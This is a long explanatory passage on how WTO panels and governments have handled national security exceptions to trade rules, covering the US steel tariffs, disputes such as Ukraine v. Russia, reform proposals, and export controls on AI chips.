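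*Soaring Abuse of "National Security" Exceptions Has Wrecked the Multilateral Trading System* (Steil and Harding, 2024) counts 95 notices in 2024 in which governments gave national security as a reason for a new regulation affecting trade. Poorer countries sent 66 of them, up from almost none in 2019. The goods included cocoa beans and doorframes, and a security rule for doorframes does invite suspicion. But the notices concern technical regulations, for which WTO rules list national security among the legitimate aims, so a government that sends one is not invoking the Article XXI exception.

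### Section 232 and the steel tariffs

Under Section 232, the US Commerce Department investigates whether imports threaten to impair national security, and the president decides how to respond. According to Lester and Zhu's *Closing Pandora's Box* (2019), the department must consider what national defence requires, whether domestic industry can supply it, and how imports affect that capacity. It must also consider how foreign competition affects the economic welfare of individual domestic industries.

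Other governments saw early that the exception could be abused. Japan complained in 1969 that the US statute did not define security, and the United States answered that a formal investigation protected against abuse. A year later the EC objected to a quota that limited oil imports to 12% of American production. It argued that the quota served the oil industry and noted that a US task force had disputed the security justification for it.

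For decades the investigations worked as a filter. Of the 31 that Lester and Zhu count up to mid-2019, 16 found no threat. Eleven found a threat, and presidents acted on eight of those. Until 2018 every restriction was on oil or petroleum products, and between 2001 and 2017 the department opened no investigations.

The Trump administration opened two Section 232 investigations in April 2017, on steel and aluminium. According to Van den Bossche and Akpofure, the Commerce Department found that the imports harmed the American economy and therefore national security as the statute defines it. Sweden had defended its restrictions on shoe imports by saying that people would lack shoes in a war. Under Section 232, an industry's economic trouble counts directly towards the security finding, so the link to war can be much weaker. In March 2018 President Trump announced tariffs of 25% on steel and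 10% on aluminium, which by one estimate applied to $44.9 billion of imports.

Trump's defence secretary, James Mattis, was sceptical. He acknowledged that the military needed about 3% of domestic production, and worried that the tariffs would damage alliances. Trump also justified the tariffs as a way to protect jobs, bring other countries to the negotiating table and punish unfair trade. At the WTO, the USTR pointed to the public comments and hearings in the investigations, and argued that members had never given up their "inherent right" to protect their security, much as the EC had argued in 1982.

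Within months, the EU put duties on about €2.8 billion of American goods, Canada on C$16.6 billion and China on about $3 billion, and Mexico, Russia and Turkey also retaliated. WTO rules give countries no right to retaliate against a security measure, but they do allow a response to a safeguard, which is temporary protection against import surges. An exporting country harmed by a safeguard may withdraw benefits of equivalent value, in some circumstances immediately. Trade lawyers call this *rebalancing*. The retaliating governments therefore declared that the American tariffs were really safeguards. Lester and Zhu, who oppose the tariffs, think this theory had little basis in law and that the retaliation broke the rules, as the tariffs had.

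Nine governments also challenged the tariffs at the WTO, and the United States filed six complaints about the retaliation. Panels rejected the American security defence in 2022. In 2023 another panel ruled that the tariffs were security measures, not safeguards, which left China's retaliation without a legal basis. The USTR welcomed the 2023 ruling as proof that the tariffs concerned security. Kho and colleagues reply that the panel only described the United States' stated aim, and that it agreed with the earlier ruling that Article XXI did not justify the tariffs.

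The United States kept using the statute despite the retaliation and the rulings. In 2025 Trump raised the duties on both metals to 50% and used Section 232 to tax imported cars, copper, lorries and timber, as well as goods with no obvious military use, such as kitchen cabinets and upholstered furniture. In January 2026 he added a 25% duty on a narrow group of advanced AI chips.

### Telling protection from security

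A strict test would deny the exception to any measure that also protects a domestic industry. This would rule out the Swedish quotas and the steel tariffs, but also many measures genuinely meant for security, because almost any restriction on imports helps some domestic producers.

A *predominant motive* test is more forgiving. A measure passes if its main aim is permitted, even if a local industry also profits. The argument for the test is that it gives producers a reason to support laws the public needs. For example, American shrimpers, who wanted less competition, supported a US ban on shrimp caught in ways that kill sea turtles. On this view, tribunals that insist on pure motives will strike down such laws, and producers will press for plain protection instead. The risk of accepting mixed motives is that every industry will look for a public cause to attach itself to.

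Sweden probably fails this test by its own account, since it first presented the quotas as a way to give shoemakers time and raised defence afterwards. It also dropped most of them within two years, although nothing suggests that its wartime needs had changed. The steel tariffs seem to fail too, given Mattis's doubts, the president's other reasons, and the exemptions for Argentina, Brazil and South Korea once they agreed to limit their exports. But Lester and Zhu concede that nobody knows Trump's true motive and that officials may have had different ones. The United States can also argue that rescuing the steel industry *was* its security aim, because its statute counts an industry's welfare as part of security. A tribunal would need its own definition of security before it could weigh security motives against economic ones, and the United States denies that any tribunal may impose one.

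It is easier to compare a measure with the need it is meant to meet, because an outsider can do so without guessing at anyone's motives. Nicaragua proposed such a test in 1985, when it asked for "some correspondence" between a measure and the situation that gave rise to it. Sweden's shoe quota does somewhat better on this test. Sweden belonged to no alliance and could not count on foreign shoes in a European war, though a stockpile of boots might have served it as well as a quota. The steel tariffs do badly, because if the military needs 3% of domestic output, production would have to collapse almost completely before the army ran short. A defender could reply that a long war would need far more steel than peacetime does, and that closed mills take years to reopen. That is a fair point, but it requires an estimate of wartime demand, which other governments could then examine.

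This comparison requires quantifying the need. Planners can count the boots and tonnes of steel they need, but nobody has a comparable figure for how capable a country's AI models must be or how many AI companies it needs. The same model can serve a bank and an army, so a government could link almost any favour it gives its own AI industry to some military use.

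## How trade panels have judged security claims since 2019

In April 2019, the first WTO panel to rule on a security claim decided Ukraine's complaint against Russia mainly by asking whether there was a real emergency and whether Russia's measures had a believable connection with it. The panel did not try to work out how much protection Russia needed. *International Trade Law Through the Cases* (Weiler, Arato and colleagues, 2025) reprints much of the reasoning. Later panels have considered the same questions but have not always given them the same weight.

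### Ukraine's complaint against Russia

After a change of government in 2014, Ukraine chose closer economic ties with the EU over joining the Russian-led Eurasian Economic Union. Russia annexed Crimea, and fighting began in eastern Ukraine. In January 2016, Russia stopped letting Ukrainian goods bound for Kazakhstan cross directly from Ukraine. They had to go through Belarus instead, with identification seals and registration cards. From July, Russia barred many goods from transit altogether.

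Russia did not argue that it had complied with the GATT's rules on freedom of transit. It asked the panel to record that Russia had invoked Article XXI and to go no further. The United States, a third party in the dispute, wanted the same result. It first said that the panel had no authority to review the claim. It later accepted that the panel had jurisdiction but called the dispute "non-justiciable", arguing that no legal standard exists for judging what a state considers necessary for its security.

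The panel first considered whether it had jurisdiction, which depended on the scope of the words "which it considers". Grammatically, the words could let the state decide only whether a measure is necessary, or also what its essential security interests are, or both of these and whether one of the listed circumstances exists. The panel rejected the widest reading because the list is there to limit the state's discretion, and it could not do so if the state alone decided whether a listed circumstance existed. It added that a member's obligations could not depend on "a mere expression of the unilateral will" of that member. It found support in the drafting history and concluded that it could review the claim.

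The panel next asked whether one of the listed circumstances in fact existed. Russia relied on an "emergency in international relations", which the panel defined as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Political and economic disputes count only if they give rise to military or public order interests. Russia was reluctant to describe the emergency and instead put a "hypothetical question" about a neighbouring country with unrest, refugees and an uncontrolled border. When the panel asked how hypothetical this was, Russia's representative pointed to a passage in one of Ukraine's own reports to the WTO. The panel accepted that, noting that the UN General Assembly had recognised an armed conflict by December 2016. It also held that responsibility for the emergency was irrelevant, so a state that attacks its neighbour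 can rely on the resulting crisis.

Third, the panel examined whether Russia had stated its interest in good faith. Essential security interests, the panel said, are those that relate to protecting a state's territory and people from outside threats and to keeping order at home. Each state may generally define its own, but it may not relabel trade interests as security interests. The further the emergency is from war, the more specifically the state must explain its interest. Russia had explained almost nothing, and the panel called its statement "minimally satisfactory" only because the emergency was so close to war.

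Finally, the panel asked whether Russia could plausibly have adopted the measures to protect its security. They would fail this test only if they were so remote from the emergency, or so unrelated to it, that nobody could believe that was their purpose. The measures limited traffic across the border of a country in armed conflict, and they passed easily. Russia alone could then decide whether they were necessary.

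*The National Security Exception at the WTO*, by Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis (2024), points out that the Russian decree behind the restrictions listed "economic security" among its purposes. The panel gave this little attention. *Separating the Political from the Economic* finds the decision legally defensible but calls the plausibility test circular. That seems right, because the panel inferred Russia's interest from the emergency, then found the measures plausible because they applied at the same border during the same emergency. It is hard to think of a restriction on Ukrainian trade that would have failed the test.

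The panel also did not rule on Ukraine's argument that Russia could not use paragraph (a) of Article XXI, which lets states withhold secret information, to avoid proving its case. Pinchis-Paulsen and colleagues worry that states may routinely refuse to answer a panel's questions.

Russia won the dispute with Ukraine, and neither side appealed. When WTO members adopted the report on 26 April 2019, Russia called the outcome well-balanced, and Ukraine welcomed the finding that panels may review national security claims. The United States called the report "seriously flawed" and complained that the panel had made Russia's arguments for it. The complaint is partly fair, because Russia had refused to argue the point, but to demand a full defence the panel would have had to order a government at war to explain its border security.

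### Qatar's complaint against Saudi Arabia

In June 2017 Saudi Arabia and several other states cut ties with Qatar, which they accused of supporting terrorism. Two months later beoutQ, a pirate broadcaster, began showing programmes owned by beIN, a Qatari sports and entertainment company. beIN could not get Saudi lawyers to sue, because lawyers who helped Qataris risked legal trouble, and the Saudi authorities did not prosecute the pirates. Qatar brought a complaint under the WTO's intellectual property agreement, whose security exception repeats the wording of Article XXI. Saudi Arabia refused any contact with Qatar, so WTO staff passed documents between them.

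Both governments accepted the four steps from the Russian case. Saudi Arabia argued that breaking off all relations was the clearest sign of an emergency. Qatar and Japan objected that this was circular, because a state could then create the emergency it relied on. The panel, which reported in June 2020, only partly avoided this objection. It relied on both the break in relations and the accusations of terrorism, without asking whether the accusations were true. It accepted protection "from the dangers of terrorism and extremism" as a sufficient statement of Saudi Arabia's interests and said this step was not demanding.

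At the last step, the panel accepted Saudi Arabia's security defence for one measure and rejected it for the other. Keeping beIN away from Saudi lawyers was plausible as part of a general policy of ending contact with Qataris. Failing to prosecute beoutQ was not, because the authorities could have prosecuted it without dealing with any Qatari. The piracy also harmed football's governing bodies, the Premier League and the BBC's production arm, which had supplied their own evidence. The plausibility test can therefore catch a bad claim, at least when the state's own account of its policy does not cover what it did.

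Saudi Arabia first said that the panel report "fully vindicated" it, according to *Saudi Arabia seeks to appeal its loss before the WTO*, by Qatar's Government Communications Office. On 28 July 2020 it appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which could no longer hear cases. *Ad Hoc Appeal Arbitration under DSU Article 25* (2020) reproduces Qatar's reply, in which Qatar offered to let arbitrators hear the appeal instead. The two countries later restored relations, and in April 2022 Qatar ended the case and stopped seeking the report's adoption.

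### American metal tariffs and Hong Kong labels

On 9 December 2022 the same three panellists issued four nearly identical reports on the American steel and aluminium tariffs, in cases brought by China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey. The United States had insisted that it did not have to say which part of Article XXI(b) it was using, and at one point said that "any and all" of the three circumstances were present. It settled only late in the proceedings on an emergency in international relations, which it described as a worldwide glut of steel and aluminium, led by China, that talks among steel-producing countries had failed to resolve. It said that without immediate action the damage to its industry might be hard to reverse.

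The panel held that an emergency must be comparable in gravity to war. It found that the evidence about the condition of American mills concerned a domestic problem, and that the glut, though international, was not serious enough. Because the tariffs did not meet this requirement, the panel did not consider what security interest the United States had or whether tariffs could plausibly serve it.

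Twelve days later, a different panel reported on a dispute over how the United States labeled goods from Hong Kong, which is a WTO member separate from China. In July 2020, after China had imposed a national security law on the territory, President Trump declared that Hong Kong was no longer autonomous enough to deserve separate treatment. American customs then required its goods to carry the mark "China". Hong Kong complained that no other member's goods had to carry another member's name, and the panel agreed that this was discrimination. The United States defended the rule by pointing to the loss of freedom and democracy in Hong Kong.

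The panel did not doubt that the American concern was international, but it held that an emergency required "a breakdown or near breakdown in the relations between states". The United States had changed selected parts of its relations with Hong Kong and continued the rest, and the panel saw no evidence that it had taken measures against China over the matter. The panel concluded that the situation was not an emergency when compared with relations between Russia and Ukraine or between Saudi Arabia and Qatar.

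That standard looks stricter than the one from 2019, which "heightened tension" could meet. It also rewards harsher reactions. *Saving the WTO from the national security exception* (Maruyama and Wolff, 2023) observes that the United States might have won if it had reacted more aggressively, and calls this a "bizarre result". In January 2023, the American ambassador to the WTO similarly said that a member "cannot be expected to wait until it is too late to act". The panel could answer that a looser standard would cover most quarrels between rivals. Even so, a government that picks a mild measure to keep talking to the other side does worse under this test than one that cuts every tie.

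The United States appealed all five reports in January 2023, which kept members from adopting them.

### The retaliation cases of 2023

Turkey was among the governments that had responded to the metal tariffs as if they were safeguards. It put extra duties of 4% to 70% on American nuts, rice, tobacco, coal, cosmetics and other goods. The United States complained, and on 19 December 2023 a panel ruled that Turkey had singled out American goods and broken its tariff ceilings on 201 product lines. The panel found that Turkey could not defend the duties as a response to a safeguard, because the United States had taken its measures "pursuant to Article XXI". Another panel had ruled against China on the same ground that August.

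The 2023 ruling on Turkey's retaliatory duties and the December 2022 decision on the US tariffs answered separate legal questions, although Trade Law Daily's *WTO Says Turkey's Retaliatory Duties on US Section 232 Measures Violate Global Trade Rules* says that the first "cuts against" the second. The Turkish case concerned whether the WTO's safeguards agreement covered the tariffs. That agreement does not apply to measures that a state takes *pursuant to* other provisions, meaning under their claimed authority. To justify the tariffs, the United States had to show that they were *consistent with* Article XXI, the security exception, meaning that they met its conditions. The 2022 panel drew this distinction when it held that the tariffs were not safeguards and then found that they failed the security exception. The passage that Trade Law Daily quotes from the 2023 report refers to the tariffs'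 "national security objectives" but does not say that there was an emergency.

Pinchis-Paulsen and colleagues object that the panels used nearly the same evidence to treat the US tariffs as security measures when judging retaliation and to reject the US security defence. They think the panels should have looked first at what the tariffs were and how they worked, and considered the American reasons later. Under the panels' approach, a government that calls its tariff a security measure can prevent lawful retaliation in the short run even if the security claim is bad. The exporting country must wait for a ruling, which the other side can then block by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, because that body has no members to hear the case. The Office of the US Trade Representative said it was pleased with the decision in the Turkish case, and repeated in the same statement that the WTO has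 no authority to second-guess security measures.

| Case | Measure | Finding | What the losing state did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine v. Russia, April 2019 | Limits on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia | Exception applies | Ukraine did not appeal; members adopted the report |
| Qatar v. Saudi Arabia, June 2020 | Keeping a Qatari company from Saudi lawyers; not prosecuting a pirate broadcaster | Exception covers the first measure but not the second | Saudi Arabia appealed; the two settled in 2022 |
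| Four states v. United States, 9 December 2022 | Tariffs on steel and aluminium | Exception does not apply: no emergency | The United States appealed and kept the tariffs |
| Hong Kong v. United States, 21 December 2022 | "China" labels on Hong Kong goods | Exception does not apply: no near breakdown in relations | The United States appealed |
| United States v. China, August 2023 | Retaliation for the metal tariffs | The tariffs were not safeguards, so the retaliation broke the rules | China appealed |
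| United States v. Turkey, December 2023 | Retaliation for the metal tariffs | The same | Turkey appealed |

Members have adopted only the first of these reports, so the only ruling with legal force is one that fully upheld the security claim.

### When a state may act, and how

Pinchis-Paulsen and colleagues argue that panels ask *when* a state may use the exception but rarely *how*. In both American cases, the analysis ended once the panel found no emergency. The United States never had to say what it was trying to protect, so nobody could tell whether a tariff or a label was a sensible way to protect it. The timing test also has a weakness, because the best evidence of a coming emergency may be intelligence that a government will not show a panel.

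The argument that a trade measure's aim matters rests on simple economics. Suppose a country wants its steel mills to produce more so that they will be available in a war. A subsidy does this without raising the price that steel users pay. A tariff of the same size yields the same extra output but raises the domestic price of steel, so it costs the country more and may leave it worse off than doing nothing.

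If the country instead wants to depend less on imports, the tariff is better than the subsidy. Suppose domestic supply is *p*/2 and domestic demand is *a* − *p*/2, where *p* is the world price and *a* is a constant. A tariff *t* raises the price for both producers and buyers, so imports fall to *a* − *p* − *t*. A subsidy *s* raises only the price producers receive, so imports fall to *a* − *p* − *s*/2. The subsidy has to be twice as large as the tariff to cut imports by the same amount, and it then wastes twice as much.

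The Trump administration mixed two aims in its case for the steel tariffs. It wanted mills to run at more than 80% of capacity, a production aim better suited to a subsidy. It also complained of too many imports, a problem better suited to a tariff. Pinchis-Paulsen and colleagues propose that panels separate such aims and then require a rational connection, meaning that a measure must at least contribute to the aim the state has named. They suggest that a panel might also ask whether the contribution is significant.

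Their proposal could help governments as well as restrain them. They describe a "missing middle" between protectionism and war, where a state expects trouble and wants to prepare. Under the present rulings, it can hardly use the emergency clause until relations have nearly collapsed, but a steel mill or a chip factory takes years to build. A panel that seriously examined the fit between a measure and its aim might accept some early measures that fail today. If panels had examined that fit instead of asking whether there was an emergency, however, the steel tariffs might well have passed, since tariffs do reduce imports.

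Panels can answer this criticism well from the text of Article XXI, which lets a state take action "which it considers necessary". The 2019 panel reasoned that these words would have no effect if a panel judged necessity for itself, and testing whether a measure contributes significantly to its aim comes close to judging necessity. The criticism is also weaker in the American cases than it may seem, because a claim has to pass every step, and a panel that finds no emergency can stop there. Pinchis-Paulsen and colleagues acknowledge that the Saudi panel did look at how a measure served its aim, if discreetly.

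A state preparing for an emergency might also rely on another part of the article, which covers goods that supply a military and applies even when there is no emergency. As of early 2024, no panel had interpreted that part.

### What the United States wants instead

The United States reads everything after "action" in Article XXI as one continuous clause, so that "which it considers" governs the list of circumstances as well as the word "necessary". On this reading, a panel has nothing to decide. Maruyama and Wolff, both former general counsels to the US Trade Representative, quote a January 2023 US proposal that harmed states seek a remedy through a non-violation complaint, in which a state claims compensation without alleging that anyone broke a rule.

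They also find some support for this in the drafting records. In January 1948 a working party on the planned trade charter described security measures in wartime or another emergency as "entirely consistent with the Charter", but said that states that lost benefits could still bring the matter to the organisation. This fits what the American delegate had told Australia the year before.

In December 2024 the Biden administration developed the idea in a paper on disputes over security measures. *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* quotes the administration's central passage, under which a harmed member can use a non-violation complaint to get help "in defining an appropriate rebalancing". The administration also offered guidelines for such complaints and asked for an agreed interpretation that would keep panels from reviewing the security claim itself.

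In a March 2026 paper, the Trump administration asks WTO members for an *authoritative interpretation*, a formal decision on what the treaty means. WTO rules require a three-quarters majority for one, and members usually seek consensus. The interpretation would cover goods, services and intellectual property. Each member would decide for itself whether its action is necessary and whether one of the listed circumstances exists, and a panel would only note that the member had invoked the exception. The administration argues that security is a political matter and that members have accepted similar terms in other trade agreements. It also calls litigation over security "futile", on the grounds that no government will withdraw a measure it thinks it needs for its security.

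Since 2019, no government has withdrawn a measure because a panel rejected its security claim, which supports the last point. But the United States contributed to that record by disabling the Appellate Body. The 2026 paper's security passage also omits the remedy that its predecessor stressed. Without that remedy, an exporter hit by a security tariff would have no claim, which is less than Australia was promised in 1947.

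The paper appeared shortly before the WTO's ministerial conference at the end of March 2026, and there is no sign that ministers adopted the proposal. A later meeting of the General Council, which runs the organisation between conferences, ended without decisions on any proposed reform, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. In October and November 2026, members held information sessions on reforming dispute settlement. The WTO's list of topics for these sessions includes alternatives to litigation, making panel reports final, and access for poorer members, but not security claims.

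### No review, but immediate rebalancing

Maruyama and Wolff accept the American view that panels should not judge security claims. They think that governments will ignore rulings against them, and that rulings in their favour can do harm, as when the 2019 panel upheld Russia's restrictions on Ukraine, which it had invaded. But they call it untenable to let a state escape its obligations just by invoking an exception. They propose letting the state decide whether to invoke the exception and requiring it to give something up in return.

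One version speeds up the non-violation complaint. The WTO's director-general would appoint a panel at once, and the panel would have 60 days to reach a preliminary finding on whether the measure had harmed the complainant's trade and by how much. The two sides would then negotiate compensation. If they could not agree, the harmed state could withdraw trade benefits of equal value.

Maruyama and Wolff prefer a version that needs no panel at the start. It copies the GATT's procedure for a member that wants to raise a tariff above its promised ceiling. The state using the exception would notify the WTO and negotiate for perhaps 60 days. Each harmed state could then withdraw equivalent benefits without permission, and states could litigate only whether it had withdrawn too much. The two think a group of willing members could start doing this among themselves, much as some already send appeals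 to arbitrators. They reject a simpler scheme, in which a state could opt out of security cases as both defendant and complainant, because harmed states would then retaliate as much as they liked.

Automatic rebalancing would be much faster than a full WTO case, which takes an estimated three to five years, and it would end the pretence that the metal tariffs were safeguards. It would also let the harmed state act before a ruling. Under the American proposal of 2024, that state would have to bring an ordinary non-violation case, and the losing state could block the ruling by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body.

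It is less certain that legally permitted retaliation would deter anyone. Maruyama and Wolff say it would restrain governments, but note that large trading powers already retaliate without permission. Retaliation in 2018 did not stop the United States from doubling its metal tariffs in 2025. A legal right to retaliate would matter more to governments that had held back for lack of one, though a small economy can do little damage to a large one by taxing its goods.

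The right to withdraw trade benefits in response to a security claim would also apply whether or not the claim was honest. It would have helped Ukraine, which got nothing from its case against Russia but could have withdrawn benefits within months. But Russia could have used the same right against countries that restricted its trade because of the invasion. The benefits a country could withdraw would also depend on how much trade it lost, which may have little to do with how serious the breach is. Hong Kong's exporters probably lose very little trade because of a "China" label, so the United States could have kept its labeling rule and lost few benefits in return.

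## Export controls on chips and AI models

An *export control* is a national rule that forbids sending goods, software or technology abroad, or requires a licence for it. Export controls matter a great deal for AI because companies train advanced models on chips that only a few countries can make. None of the security measures that WTO panels have judged since 2019 was an export control. For decades, governments screened sensitive exports with little argument at the WTO. *A Proposed Interpretation of GATT Article XXI (b) (ii)* (Ikeda, 2023) attributes this to self-restraint, since states did not use the screening for economic gain, "at least in a grave way". The semiconductor dispute between China and the United States is largely about whether states still show that restraint.

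### Breaking the ordinary rules

Two basic GATT rules restrict export controls on chips. Article I, the most-favoured-nation rule, requires a member to treat like products the same regardless of which member they are going to, and it expressly covers rules and formalities for exports. Requiring a licence for exports to China but not to Germany seems to break this rule. Article XI allows a government to impose taxes and similar charges on chip exports but forbids it to ration or refuse them, including through "export licences or other measures".

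Jaffe (2026), in *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*, tests both claims against the case law and thinks neither is certain to succeed. On Article XI, most of the evidence is against the argument the United States could make that the drafters only meant licences for sharing out a quota. In 1988 a panel held that Japan had restricted its chip exports partly by taking up to three months to issue licences. In 1999 another panel, ruling on India's import limits, held that any licensing system is a restriction if officials are free to refuse a licence. WTO members must also report all their quantitative restrictions and name the provision that justifies each one. WTO guidance lists Article XXI among the possible justifications, which would be pointless if security controls fell outside Article XI.

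Jaffe is more doubtful about Article I, because no tribunal has applied it to a security export control. He adds that the United States, the EU and Japan did not rely on it when they challenged China's limits on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. But those limits applied to all foreign buyers, so they did not discriminate between countries. The American chip controls single out China and a few other destinations, which the wording of Article I forbids.

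If the controls break these rules, the United States must justify them under Article XXI. The part on nuclear materials does not cover chips, and the part on emergencies has become very hard to satisfy. Kim (2025), writing about the 2022 CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories, reads the panel rulings as limiting that part to war or a complete severance of relations. That may be slightly too strict, since the Hong Kong panel also accepted a near breakdown, but the United States and China seem far from even that, as they still trade on a vast scale and their presidents still meet. The part on military supplies is more promising because it applies in peacetime, and the Hong Kong panel remarked that it does not concern the gravity of a situation.

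### The military supply clause, word by word

The clause covers action "relating to the traffic in arms, ammunition and implements of war". It also covers action relating to trade in "other goods and materials" if the traders intend to supply a military establishment, directly or indirectly.

The WTO's Appellate Body has read "relating to" in another GATT exception, for conserving natural resources, as requiring "a close and genuine relationship of ends and means". Ikeda would apply the same test to security, but adjust it because a state may need to ease some arms exports, for instance to its allies, as well as block others. "Traffic" means trade, and the French text uses *commerce* in the second half of the clause.

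"Implements of war" is harder to interpret. Read loosely, it could include soldiers' shoes, which would have supported Sweden's 1975 quotas on shoe imports. Ikeda reads it narrowly, so that a chip built to military specifications would count but a powerful commercial chip would not. On that reading, the chips in ordinary data centres fall under "other goods and materials", a category limited only by the words about purpose.

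The drafters added "directly or indirectly" in August 1947 to satisfy Australia. Before the Second World War, Australia had banned iron ore exports because it believed Japan would use the ore for military purposes. The ore would have gone first to ordinary smelters, and the Australian delegate doubted that a smelter could be called a military establishment. Australia therefore proposed an exception for export bans that a country considered necessary to its "long term plans for defence or security". Canada and Norway had worries similar to those of the American delegate, who objected that "you could restrict almost anything in the world on that ground" and offered the words "directly or indirectly" instead. He explained that the clause would apply if the exporting country "is satisfied" that the goods were meant for a military establishment, whether "immediately or ultimately", and Australia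 accepted the wording.

Both sides in the chip dispute can use this history. It shows that a product can pass through several civilian hands and still fall within the clause. It also shows that the drafters refused to let states restrict exports on the basis of long-term security plans, and a policy of keeping ahead of a rival in AI closely resembles one. Ikeda adds that iron had far more military use then than it does now. In Japan's supply plan for 1939, the army and navy needed 1,429,000 tons of steel and general civilian users 1,266,000. In the United States in 2010, defence used about 3% of the steel supply.

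The words "for the purpose of" make the test depend on why the goods are traded, so it is not enough that an army could use a chip. But the American delegate's phrase "is satisfied" leaves much of the judgement to the exporting state, and a panel would probably ask only whether that state had good grounds for its belief. Such grounds are easy to imagine if the buyer is a laboratory that works for an army, but much harder to find if it is a company that rents computing power to thousands of customers, most of them commercial.

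"Military establishment" had a specific meaning for the Americans. In July 1947, a few weeks before the drafters finished the clause, Congress put the army, navy and air force into a single organisation called the National Military Establishment. The phrase probably covers a defence ministry and its research boards as well as fighting units, but it is hard to extend to a country's whole technology industry.

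Ikeda warns that a broad reading would cover nearly everything, since supply chains are so connected that even cotton might reach an army. To prevent this, he proposes that a panel consider how likely the product is to reach a military establishment, how militarily sensitive it is and how widely civilians use it, and whether the state imposing the control faces military tension. The first and last factors support controls on advanced AI chips. Jaffe cites a Reuters report from January 2024 that Chinese military bodies had obtained chips made by Nvidia, the leading AI chip company, despite the American ban, and the United States and China are in obvious tension over Taiwan. The case is weaker on civilian use, because banks, hospitals and universities use the same chips.

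A panel would also need evidence, but the best evidence that chips are reaching an army is likely to be intelligence, which a state may withhold under paragraph (a) of Article XXI. *Dual-Use Items and the WTO* proposes standards of proof for controls on *dual-use* goods, which have both civilian and military uses, because a vague standard lets states exploit the controls for economic advantage. Under a strict standard, however, a government with a real but secret reason for its controls might lose the case.

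### Czechoslovakia, South Korea and China

In 1949 Czechoslovakia complained that the United States was breaking Article I of the GATT by licensing exports to some European countries and refusing them to others, mainly in the east. The United States replied that Article I did not require uniform formalities for security restrictions, and that Article XXI covered its controls in any case. An American official had said the controls were for goods that would add to "the military potential" of other countries. Czechoslovakia objected that "practically everything may be a possible element of war potential", and that the treaty mentioned only military establishments.

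The United States said it examined applications individually. In one case, an exporter declared that some ball bearings were for farm machinery, but experts concluded from their size and precision that they were for aircraft or other military equipment. That is the sort of evidence the clause seems to call for. But the United States refused to name the goods it considered most strategic, saying that naming them would harm its security, so other members could not check whether the ball bearing case was typical.

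The members rejected the complaint by 17 votes to one. Cuba and Pakistan argued that Article XXI overrode Article I, and the Canadian chairman declined to put the question of Article I to a vote. The members did not explain why they accepted the American defence or what counts as supplying a military establishment. Since the complaint came from a new Soviet ally at the start of the Cold War, the vote probably reflects the members' politics more than their reading of the clause.

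Export controls then almost disappeared from trade disputes. The United States and its allies coordinated them in a separate body from 1949, and since 1996 a larger group of countries has used the Wassenaar Arrangement, which keeps agreed lists of weapons and dual-use goods. A control that many countries agree on is less likely to look like protectionism.

In 2019 Japan tightened its licensing of three products that South Korean companies needed to make semiconductors. It stopped issuing bulk licences, which cover many shipments at once, for exports to South Korea but kept them for other countries. South Korea complained to the WTO that September under Articles I and XI, and accused Japan of using the controls for diplomatic goals unrelated to security. Japan never answered in writing. Its trade minister said at a press conference that the controls complied with WTO rules, and South Korea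 withdrew the complaint in March 2023, before any panel ruled.

Research that Jaffe cites found that the controls drastically cut trade in the affected chemicals between Japan and South Korea, while both countries traded more with the United States. South Korea also exported more chip-making equipment to China, which may mean that some South Korean companies were moving production there. If so, controls that Japan presented as a security measure helped build up the chip industry in China, which Japan regards as a much greater threat than South Korea.

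China's complaint against the United States, known as DS615, is the largest of these disputes. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking equipment. The rule also limited how Americans could help Chinese chip factories and covered some products that foreign companies make with American technology. China filed its complaint that December and widened it in September 2023 and January 2025, after the United States had added further controls.

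China argues that the United States uses its controls to weaken other countries' technology and "to preserve its technology edge". It points out that the American control list covers about 2,800 items, against about 1,800 in the international lists, and that American officials presume they will refuse many licences for Chinese buyers but approve licences for some other countries. China also quotes the 2018 US statute behind the controls, which makes it national policy to keep America's lead in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. The statute treats that lead as necessary for national security. As with the steel tariffs, American law counts an economic advantage as part of security, and the United States can pursue that advantage in good faith.

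The United States agreed to talks but told China that national security is a political matter the WTO cannot review. It later told the countries that complained about its 2025 tariffs the same thing. Russia and Taiwan asked to join the talks. The United States turned Russia down because of its invasion of Ukraine. It accepted Taiwan, whose industry had 26% of the world's semiconductor revenue in 2021, according to the USTR.

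Jaffe concludes that it is a close call whether the controls break the ordinary trade rules, and that a defence under Article XXI is "somewhere between likely and a close call". He expects the United States to have little trouble showing a security interest or a plausible link between it and the controls. When US officials tightened the rules in December 2024, they said they wanted to slow China's military modernisation and weapons programmes and limit its ability to repress human rights. The first two aims fit the military supply clause, but the third fits only if the military carries out the repression.

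Jaffe's defence is strongest for chips, since there is some evidence that the Chinese military has bought them. It is weaker for the rest of the 2022 rule. A machine that makes chips for phones and cars is several steps further from military use than a chip is, so it is harder to say that anyone is selling the machine to supply soldiers.

A ruling may never come. China could have asked for a panel from early 2023, but the case had not gone to one as of April 2026. National Law Review's *Chips Chatter* noted within days of the complaint that the United States could negate any ruling by appealing it. China may also have reason to stop at consultations, because a narrow panel reading of Article XXI would limit its own export controls too.

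### What the later controls do to the security claim

A panel looking for signs of another purpose would find some in how both governments have used their controls since the complaint. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold in China in return for export licences. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell a more powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%.

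Giving the US Treasury a share of the revenue does nothing to stop an army from using the chips, so it could not make a dangerous sale safe. If the chips were already safe enough to sell, there was no security reason to refuse a licence until the companies paid. The administration's best reply is that allowing the sales and charging for them were separate decisions. Officials could have judged that these chips were far enough behind the best ones, and that it was better to keep China dependent on American suppliers, and then charged for the licence as well. That position is coherent, but it means the government was weighing commercial advantage when it decided which chips could be sold.

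The United States has also traded controls away. In September 2025 it extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to any business at least half owned by them, and within weeks it agreed to pause the change for a year if China relaxed its controls on critical minerals. The deal does not prove bad faith, because governments also give up real security measures in arms treaties. But it makes it harder to defend what the United States told WTO members in March 2026, that no government will withdraw a measure it thinks it needs for its security.

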